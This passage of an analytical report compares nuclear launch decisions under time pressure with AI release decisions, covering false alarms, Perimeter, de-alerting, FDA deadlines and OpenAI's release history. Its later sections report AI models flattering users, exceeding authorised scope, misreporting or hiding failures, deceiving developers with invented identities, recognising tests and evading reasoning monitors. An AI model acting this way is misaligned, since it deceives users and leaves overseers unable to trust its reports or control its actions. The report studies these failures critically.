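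Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree, a diagram of all the combinations of events that could lead to a mistaken launch. For each combination, they multiplied the yearly rate of false alarms by the chance that the alarm would reach the president and the chance that the president would then launch. They added the results and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different inputs. They assumed that a US-Russian crisis would most likely begin about once in 50 years and would last between 13 and 30 days.

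| Assumption | Average yearly risk | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

These ranges are so wide that the averages should not be relied on heavily. The alarm records were already 30 years old when the model was published, and NORAD had stopped releasing new ones. The model also needs a failure rate for safeguards that have never been seen to fail. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then adjusted for the record. After n successes and no failures, this gives an average failure rate of 1 / (n + 2). They knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a false alarm, Yeltsin's in 1995. With that one success, the formula gives a failure rate of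 one in three. Part of the estimated risk therefore comes from a lack of evidence about leaders, not from evidence that they are likely to launch.

### What people choose when they have 15 minutes

Since real cases are so rare, the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt used virtual reality to put people in the president's position. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes sessions held between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. Participants learned that missiles were heading for the United States, and they had 15 minutes to respond. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's Hamburg institute, IFSH, reports that advisers offered three retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

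In a newspaper report republished as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that most participants chose one of the three strikes and very few decided not to respond. Weiner said that participants felt they were deciding under uncertainty. She and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether a president would weigh the options as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes. The participants were students and policy professionals rather than presidents, and their choices could not kill anyone. But a president might also have had little practice, and the experiment reproduced the short, structured briefing that Blair thinks pushes presidents towards launching.

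Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey in which Weiner later tested one feature of that briefing. More people declined to launch when "don't launch" appeared on the list of options than when the list contained only strikes. Many of those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They were free to refuse even when the option was not listed, but apparently did not think of it. A separate survey by Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose a strike that would kill 100,000 people when the options also included one that would kill two million. This was true even of some people who had previously rejected any strike.

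To address this problem, Weiner wants every briefing to present the option not to launch as prominently as the others, which would take almost no extra time. The papers for an AI release meeting could likewise list "do not release yet" beside the possible release dates.

### Did the safeguards work?

Officials who examined the American alarms mostly found them reassuring. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people recognised the bad data and prevented any irreversible step. Brown had reached a similar conclusion in 1979. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated" and points out that the United States has never held a missile attack conference.

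The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He treated the alarms as "normal accidents", failures bound to happen now and then in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that officials had persuaded themselves the command system was foolproof, and that they blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician when the system's design was at fault. He thought the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

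The coincidence with a missile test was plausible. The Soviet training launch that triggered a threat assessment conference took place on 15 March 1980, only 80 days before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, officers could not have dismissed the numbers on the grounds that the sensors showed nothing. The failed software repair on 6 June also supports Sagan, because NORAD thought it had dealt with a fault it did not yet understand.

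Even people who trusted the safeguards saw problems. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. The crews had seemed confused after they rejected the data in June, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began with the same kind of error. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of a "complacency about handling [false alarms] that disturbs me". *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), by the audit office of Congress, concluded that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The Soviet Union might have noticed American bombers preparing to take off and raised its own alert, the kind of spiral that Schelling described.

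A record of near misses can set an upper limit on the risk. If the yearly chance of a mistaken launch were p, the chance of 37 years without one would be (1 − p)^37. This is below 5% when p is above about 8%, so Barrett and colleagues reject average estimates above that level. But a long run without a mistaken launch is quite likely even at a yearly risk of 1%, as the earlier 40-year example showed. Over a century, a 1% yearly risk would make a mistaken launch more likely than not, while a yearly risk of 0.01% would leave the chance at about 1%.

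The record is much better evidence of how often alarms occur than of how often the last safeguard would fail. Four American alarms reached a threat assessment conference in 18 months, and staff stopped all four before they reached the president's conference. But a safeguard that failed half the time would still succeed four times in a row about once in 16. All four alarms also happened outside a nuclear crisis, when officers had good reason to expect a mistake and could take a few minutes to look for it.

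## How have nuclear states tried to gain time, and what worked?

Submarines have probably done more than any other measure to let nuclear leaders wait, because an enemy cannot destroy missiles it cannot find. Nuclear states have also tried to guarantee retaliation even if their leaders are killed, to make missiles slower to launch, and to prevent false alarms with hotlines and launch notices. They agreed to the hotlines and notices fairly easily, but the United States and Russia have refused to make the silo missiles they still rely on slower to launch, partly because they fear that a crisis could start a race to make them ready again.

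### Submarines and the means to command them

A state whose forces can survive a first strike needs more certainty to justify a launch, as the threshold formula showed, and it can also have less need to keep those forces ready to fire. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel reported in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997) that about half of the American missile submarines then at sea were on "modified alert" while they travelled to their launch stations. Their crews would have needed about 18 hours to prepare to fire, partly because they had to remove flood plates from the launch tubes. The navy could accept this delay because the submarines stayed hidden throughout.

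Russia gained much less from its submarines. It had 26, but usually only two were on patrol because it was short of money and trained crews. About 40 regiments of truck-mounted missiles, which could have hidden in the countryside, stayed in their garages. Missiles on railway cars also stayed in their bases, where the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had confined them in 1991 as a step away from confrontation. This made them easier to destroy. According to Blair and colleagues, Russia's General Staff apparently feared that it could retaliate with only tens of missiles after an American first strike. Russia therefore prepared some docked submarines and garaged missiles to launch on warning.

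The United States had thousands of warheads safely at sea, but it still kept its silo missiles ready to launch on warning. Blair and colleagues attribute this to the vulnerability of the silos and of the command system, including the political leaders in Washington. A submarine that survives an attack is of little use if nobody can order it to fire. From 1961 to 1990, the United States therefore kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, whose crew could order a launch if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, notes that the Americans told the Soviet Union about the aircraft. Soviet planners then knew that killing the president would not prevent retaliation.

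In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010), a former US diplomat responsible for nuclear non-proliferation, proposed building on this approach with missile defences and better protection for the command network. These would let a president credibly plan to absorb an attack before retaliating. The missiles would stay as ready as before, so nobody would give up a military advantage. But missile defences can make waiting riskier for the other side. Soviet leaders feared the shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983 because it might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike.

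Submarines may also become easier to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Jack Shanahan (2025) warns that an AI system that could reliably track submerged submarines or mobile launchers would weaken confidence in retaliation and make a first strike more tempting.

### Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union tried to give its leaders more time to decide whether to launch by speeding up the other steps. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon study, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces. He said that radar could confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles took 60 seconds to get ready, so the leaders could spend more than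 ten minutes deciding. An older missile that took 20 minutes to prepare could not have launched in time. Soviet leaders had time to think only because their missiles could launch almost at once, and that same ability worried American planners.

Even that margin looked doubtful after the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983. According to Thompson, Soviet planners then assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact.

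Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985, offered another way to gain time. Its designers wanted to guarantee retaliation even if a strike killed the country's leaders. In Thompson's account, a senior official first had to switch it on during a crisis. It would then use seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it would check whether its links to the General Staff's war room still worked. If they did, and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it would shut down. If the links were dead, it would pass the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person could fire command missiles, which would radio launch orders to the surviving weapons while the missiles were in flight.

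Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". A leader who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch it on and wait. If the signal came from a flock of geese, Perimeter would not trigger a launch. If it came from real missiles, the Soviet Union could still retaliate after losing Moscow. Waiting would also give the leader much better evidence, because an explosion at home is far easier to confirm than a launch on another continent.

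The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence that Perimeter calmed anyone. Yarynich was defending his own work, and Thompson names no crisis in which a leader switched the system on and waited. Former Soviet officials also disagree about what they built. Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Korobushin had told the same interviewer that the system was in place, would be switched on only in a crisis, and would not need anyone to press a button. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, quote another general who said that the Soviet Union had stopped developing automatic systems because they were "too dangerous and unreliable".

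A Soviet test gives some firmer evidence. The Independent reported Blair's finding that on 13 November 1984 US intelligence tracked the launches, 40 minutes apart, of a Soviet communications rocket and a remotely fired SS-18 missile. The test suggests that the command missiles worked, but not that sensors could fire them without a human decision.

If Korobushin was right about the trigger, faulty sensors could have started a war during a crisis without anyone deciding to launch. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* lists a false signal in this system as one of three main routes to accidental war between the United States and Russia. A human in the bunker might have offered little protection, because the person on duty could have been a junior officer, cut off from everyone else, whose instruments all indicated that the country had been destroyed. Yarynich told Thompson, who had asked,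 that he did not know whether he would launch in that position.

Perimeter's secrecy created a further danger. The system could reassure Soviet leaders while it stayed secret, but it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had not known about it. An American planner might therefore have believed that a strike on the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

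### De-alerting and the race to restore readiness

De-alerting means physical or procedural changes that make nuclear weapons slower to launch. The best-known example came in September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. President George H. W. Bush stood down the bombers that crews had for decades kept ready to take off within minutes, and the air force soon put their nuclear weapons in storage. He also took 450 silo missiles and the missiles on ten submarines off alert. A week later, Gorbachev ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated. Blair and colleagues point out that the American steps took only a few days.

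They wanted both countries to go much further. The steps they discussed differ greatly in how long they would take to reverse:

| Step | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|
| No longer aiming missiles at each other's country, as agreed in 1994 | Seconds |
| Disabling the launchers of truck-mounted missiles | At least a few hours |
| Keeping submarines on low alert | At least 24 hours |
| Removing the warheads from silo missiles | Weeks |

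Another option was to pin open the switches that let silo missiles ignite, so that a maintenance crew would have to enter each silo before its missile could launch. Any delay longer than the incoming missiles' flight time would force leaders to wait until they knew whether an alarm was real.

Ford and other critics think that such delays could make a crisis more dangerous before any alarm sounds. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to restore their missiles. One starts at noon, and the other notices and starts at six that evening. For six hours the next day, only the first country can fire. It may be tempted to attack during those hours, and the second country has good reason to start preparing at the slightest sign of trouble. Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany hurried to mobilise because it feared losing its advantage once Russia's larger army was ready. He argues that keeping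 some missiles ready gives leaders less reason to take such provocative steps early in a crisis.

The steps would also be hard to interpret, because a country may raise its alert level to prepare an attack, to show how serious it is, or to protect its weapons from a strike (Perkovich, 2026). Perkovich's example is the Soviet missile forces in the Far East, which went on higher alert for several days during the border clashes with China in March 1969.

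Ford doubts that inspections would solve the problem. If each country can see the other restoring its missiles, it will hurry to do the same. If they can't see this, each may suspect the other of cheating and secretly keep some of its own missiles ready. The delays would also have to be equal, though the two countries rely on different weapons. For example, a rule that sent submarines back to port to collect their warheads would affect the United States more. Ford does not accept 1991 as a precedent either, because the two sides no longer thought they needed most of the weapons involved, and both kept powerful missile forces on alert.

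Blair and colleagues, who support de-alerting, proposed in 1997 to verify it by counting submarines in port by satellite, checking missiles during inspections already allowed under the START I arms treaty, and later using electronic seals that would reveal whether anyone had reinstalled a removed part. These methods could expose secret cheating, but they would not stop an open race. They are also harder to use now, because START I expired in 2009 and inspections under its successor, New START, stopped in 2020.

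A hidden reserve better addresses both the race to restore weapons and the problem of unequal delays. The 1997 plan would have left the United States with up to 576 warheads on six submarines at sea. If these survived, an enemy that won the race by six hours could destroy the silos but would still face retaliation a day later. Russia would have had 128 to 400 warheads on only two submarines at sea, and 9 to 18 more on hidden trucks. If it lost one submarine, it could have lost a large part of its reserve, so it would have had more reason to race. According to Ford, Blair himself accepted that a rush to restore weapons would be unstable, and suggested that a few ready forces, together with inactive weapons that an enemy could not destroy, would provide "ballast".

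Other researchers think the critics exaggerate the danger. In *New Report*, Kristensen calls the re-alerting race a "straw man". The study behind that article, Kristensen and McKinzie's *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), argues that the high alert levels sustain themselves: "forces are on alert because there are forces on alert". In *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations*, Kristensen reports that Yarynich, though proud of Perimeter, also concluded with co-authors that both countries could greatly reduce their alert levels without making a crisis less stable.

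A rough calculation shows that this disagreement depends on the risk of a mistaken launch and the chance that a re-alerting race ends in war. Barrett and colleagues' model assumed about one US-Russian crisis every 50 years. For the case where leaders believe false alarms only in a crisis, it put the average risk of a mistaken launch at 1% a year. If de-alerting removed all of that risk, re-alerting races would have to turn more than half of all crises into wars to cancel the benefit. That threshold falls to about one crisis in seven at the model's median risk of 0.3%, and to one in 2,000 at the bottom of its range, 0.001%. The evidence on false alarms is too weak to say which risk estimate is right, and nobody has measured how likely a race is to end in war.

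As a candidate, Obama promised to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert", but his administration sided with the critics of doing so. Its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review warned against "giving an adversary the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". The same review aimed to "maximize the time available to the President", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) found that the United States and Russia still had many hundreds of weapons ready to launch within minutes.

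### Deciding only after impact

Montoya and Kemp propose keeping the missiles ready but waiting for a confirmed detonation before launching them. This avoids the re-alerting race because the missiles are already on alert. It also protects against any false alarm that does not include an explosion.

A rival could not easily tell whether a president would keep a promise not to launch on warning of an attack. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, argues that the promise needs no verification, because a country that stops launching on warning can no longer start a war over its own false alarm, whatever its rival does. By contrast, a country that disables its missiles has to worry about whether its rival has done the same.

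A policy of waiting requires that the president be able to give an order after the first explosions. The Pentagon's study of an attack on the command system cast doubt on that, and Ford wanted to protect the command network for the same reason. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders also did not trust their own communications, launch systems or missiles to work after an attack, and that they preferred to strike first if war seemed certain.

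The rule also has to hold when the people who operate the weapons object to it. In 1962, Defense Secretary McNamara ordered numerical locks on American nuclear weapons to prevent an unauthorised launch. According to Thompson, Strategic Air Command disliked the restriction and set all the codes to strings of zeros, and the Pentagon did not find out until 1977.

### Hotlines and launch notices

Better communication gives leaders fewer reasons for alarm without changing the weapons themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their governments in 1963. A leader can use it to ask about a suspicious event, but how much the answer helps depends on how far the two sides trust each other. Thompson describes an American defence official in the 1970s who worried that a Soviet leader might order a small strike, blame it on a renegade officer and use the hotline to ask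 the president not to respond.

Advance notice avoids some of this difficulty because it arrives before anyone is frightened. Under a 1988 agreement, the two countries tell each other at least 24 hours before they launch a long-range ballistic missile, and say where it will take off and land. A training launch like the Soviet one that alarmed NORAD in March 1980 would now require advance notice. But such notice cannot prevent a false alarm caused by a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds.

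Advance notice also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia about its 1995 research rocket weeks before the launch, but the message never got to the radar crews. They tracked the rocket for about eight minutes before senior officers could see that it was heading out to sea. By then, the deadline for a response was only a few minutes away.

These channels have survived long periods of hostility, but governments do not always use them fully. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) reports that Russia's defence ministry acknowledged receiving some notifications about American bomber patrols but thought there was "room for improvement". Sending a notice takes very little effort and doesn't weaken the sender's defences, which probably explains why both sides accepted the practice during the Cold War.

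### Keeping humans in charge

Recent agreements concern who decides to launch. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI should never replace human judgment in a launch, though Shanahan notes that the agreement is not binding. He also notes that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI contained a similar promise, which the final version left out. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that the US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop.

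The AI Frontiers article argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on human control over the use of nuclear weapons because neither would have considered handing that decision to a machine. They therefore gave up little by agreeing, and neither gained more time to decide. The article also warns that new missiles able to manoeuvre around sensors could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A human would still decide, but with even less time to check the warning.

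Messmer (2025) suggests in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI could give leaders more time to think by analysing warning data faster. But it could also raise false alarms that operators have neither the time nor the information to challenge, since it is hard to see how a neural network reached its conclusion. There is also very little data from real nuclear crises to train it on. She proposes extending the Biden-Xi agreement to all nuclear states.

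Launch readiness has not fallen. In its defence act for 2022, Congress ordered an independent "failsafe" review of American protections against mistaken or unauthorised launches, but American silo missiles remain on alert. China is moving towards faster launch. American officials say it is building the satellites, radars and silos for what Chinese strategists call an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning.

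### Where delay has lasted

Nuclear states have mostly kept delays that carried little risk and resisted those that left them exposed. American submarine crews could take 18 hours to prepare to launch because nobody could find them, and the 1991 stand-down lasted because both sides had other missiles on alert. Russia, with most of its submarines in port, made its missiles quicker to launch. The United States refused to slow the launch of its silo missiles because it feared an enemy might act before they were ready again.

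Two cases do not fit this pattern well. American submarines made it much less dangerous to wait, yet the silo missiles stayed on alert. China has only about 600 warheads, against 3,700 in the American arsenal, and for decades it had even fewer, yet it had none on alert when Kristensen and McKinzie did their study. They found that only the United States, Russia, France and Britain did.

The two countries' aims may explain the difference. American war plans required the destruction of a long list of military targets, so losing the silo missiles mattered even if the submarines survived. A country that only wants to be sure of some retaliation can accept heavy losses and still wait. If that is right, how much a decision-maker loses by waiting depends on its own aims as well as on what a rival can do. An AI developer that wants to be first with every new model would then find a pause much harder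 to accept than a developer that only needs to stay competitive.

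## Do deadlines and rivals lead to worse release decisions?

Time pressure seems to have made decisions worse in drug approval and structural biology, two fields where researchers have measured its effects. There is less evidence about AI. Journalists have documented much shorter testing, and OpenAI has admitted to one release it should not have made, but nobody has shown that a shortage of time caused a bad release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a finished model even though its rivals were close behind.

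### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before it can be sold in the United States. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards these reviews, and in return the FDA has promised to decide by set dates. By 2008, it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law required the FDA to meet its dates, but it depended on the fees, which Congress had to renew every five years.

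Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, looked at what happened to drugs after approval. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadline. They then compared the drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at any other time:

| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
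|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. If 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons, a ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the deadline group were too. Because withdrawals are rare, the estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

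FDA staff objected in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that correcting them left the differences no longer statistically significant. Carpenter and his colleagues acknowledged errors and published a correction, but maintained that the pattern held. The ratios in the table come from the original article, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and a different group of co-authors, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this was because the deadlines cut into deliberation late in the review.

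The result might also arise because some drugs are harder to assess than others. A straightforward application gets a quick decision, while a doubtful one is still under review as the deadline approaches, and doubtful drugs would cause more safety problems however long the review took. But the drugs that ran past the deadline were probably at least as difficult, and KFF Health News reports that drugs given the additional time and scrutiny had fewer safety problems. Difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation, but still a possible one, because the FDA chose which drugs to hold past the deadline and may have picked the ones with the most obvious faults.

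The deadlines may still have been worthwhile. Patients were getting new medicines more than a year sooner on average, which could justify a few more withdrawals. But the studies suggest that a fixed date can change the decision itself, even when the people deciding are allowed to miss it.

### Scientists racing to publish first

Rivals can create time pressure without an official deadline. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) modelled scientists who must choose how long to work on a project. Working longer improves the research but raises the chance that another team will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush these projects the most and do them worst.

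A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Let Q(t) be the quality of the work after t weeks, as a share of the best possible, and let λ be the weekly chance that a rival publishes first. If coming second earns nothing, a plan to work for t weeks has an expected reward of

Q(t) × e^(−λt), which is largest when Q′(t) / Q(t) = λ.

The scientist should therefore stop work and publish when another week would improve the work by a smaller percentage than the weekly risk of losing everything. Suppose each week makes up about a tenth of what the work still lacks, so that its quality after t weeks is Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10). If the weekly risk is 1%, the best time to publish is after 24 weeks, when the work is at 91% quality. If the risk is 5%, the best time is after 11 weeks, at 67% quality.

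The size of the prize for coming first matters just as much. If the runner-up receives 80% of the reward, the best plan at a weekly risk of 5% is to work for about 42 weeks to reach 99% quality. This calculation places no value on the scientist's own time. So a team that believes second place is worthless will publish much weaker work than one that expects to keep most of the credit, even if both face the same rivals.

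Hill and Stein tested their predictions with the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Each structure comes with objective measures of its quality. They estimated a structure's potential from what scientists knew about the protein beforehand, and measured competition by how many teams deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein at around the same time. They measured speed by the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure. Structures with more potential drew more competition, took less time and were of lower quality.

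Because promising structures might simply be harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The links between potential, speed and quality were weaker among these scientists, which would be surprising if difficulty were the whole explanation. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun concludes that competition need not lead to worse work if researchers have different incentives. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Data Bank's founding in 1971.

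The scientists rushed even though losing a race did them fairly little harm. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, an earlier study of the same field, Hill and Stein (2023) found that the winners received more attention, but not all of it. Teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work at all.

AI developers are in a similar position, because the most valuable models attract the most rivals. But when a protein structure is poor, another team can redo it, and most of the loss is money. A released model can harm people outside the company, and the developer may ignore much of that harm when deciding how long to test. It could then stop testing too early for the public's good, even if it has judged its own interests correctly.

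### Shorter testing and late reports

The earliest well-documented AI case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that the tests had been sufficient, but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

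The Wall Street Journal also reported in September 2024 that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. According to its sources, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. But OpenAI's August 2024 safety report, the system card, rated persuasion as borderline "medium". The company's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated "medium". If that rating is right, slower testing would have made the result more reliable but would not have changed the release decision.

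In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, with some getting less than a week for o3. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One of them told the paper that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. If that account is accurate, a one-week test would have missed them. The paper also reported criticism that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

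Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well and needed less time because it had automated many of its tests. OpenAI also said that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to those it released. Nobody showed that the short tests had missed a dangerous ability in o3, so the report is good evidence that testers had less time but weak evidence that releasing the model was wrong.

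Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published the model card, a summary of the model's safety, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. Critics said the first version of the card had too little detail to be of much use, and a group of British MPs later accused Google of breaking an international promise to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The delay does not prove that the testing was late or careless, but for three weeks outsiders had to rely on Google's assurance that it had tested the model.

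### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest bad decision of this period was OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and published its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

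In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It later said it thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions. It launched the update and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

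The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the training had rewarded answers that users liked and the trial then measured whether users liked the answers. A flattering model would do well on both. The expert testers were a more independent check, and they disagreed with the favorable results.

OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline or a rival. OpenAI had the warning before the launch, so another week of the same tests would probably have produced the same good numbers and the same doubts. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate the doubts, for example by writing a test for flattery. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

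### A model held back: GPT-6.1 Astra

The best counterexample is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on safety. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

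The failures appear to have come with an improvement in the model. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), Jain describes a model that had become more persistent in completing its tasks, an ability that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent assistant that lacks permission to open a file may give up and ask, or it may look for another way in. If it leaves such a workaround out of its report, its user is unlikely to notice.

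Accounts differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the model or delayed it. As Jackson (2026) explains in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the difference is small in practice because the company said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. OpenAI could keep the costly early part of the training and work on the behaviour that had failed the tests.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to go ahead. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Jackson notes that some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected sceptics to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the technology sound powerful, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes a publicity stunt less likely.

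Other circumstances made it easier to wait. OpenAI had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It was also under political scrutiny. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI had just paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company with an ageing product and no such scrutiny might have decided differently.

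It is also unclear how high a standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, since it was compared with GPT-6 Astra, a model already on sale that had serious problems of its own. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Jackson quotes examples, such as inventing identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it described as real.

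OpenAI expanded the discussion of the limits of its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after publication, according to the card's change log. The company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Customers who read the card on the first day saw a less cautious version, though the log does not show whether haste was the reason.

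### What OpenAI released in November

OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another member of the 6.1 family. On 17 November, 50 days after the shelving, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to company figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), the new Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

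The safety results were less clearly an improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card OpenAI published with the models. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

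One of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra was poor reporting of its own actions, and the model that replaced it still reported some things less fully than GPT-6 Astra did. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a news report that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline does not name the comparison model. During the seven weeks, OpenAI may have reduced the fault to a level it considered acceptable. Or it may have accepted in November a level it had rejected in September, because by then it had gone longer without a new top model. Scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests would help settle this.

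Even those scores would not fully settle the question, because a release decision depends on a model's safeguards as well as its behaviour. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to the November models. A somewhat less truthful model could be safer if it were monitored much more closely, although monitoring helps less if the model evades it more easily.

### When does shorter testing lead to a worse decision?

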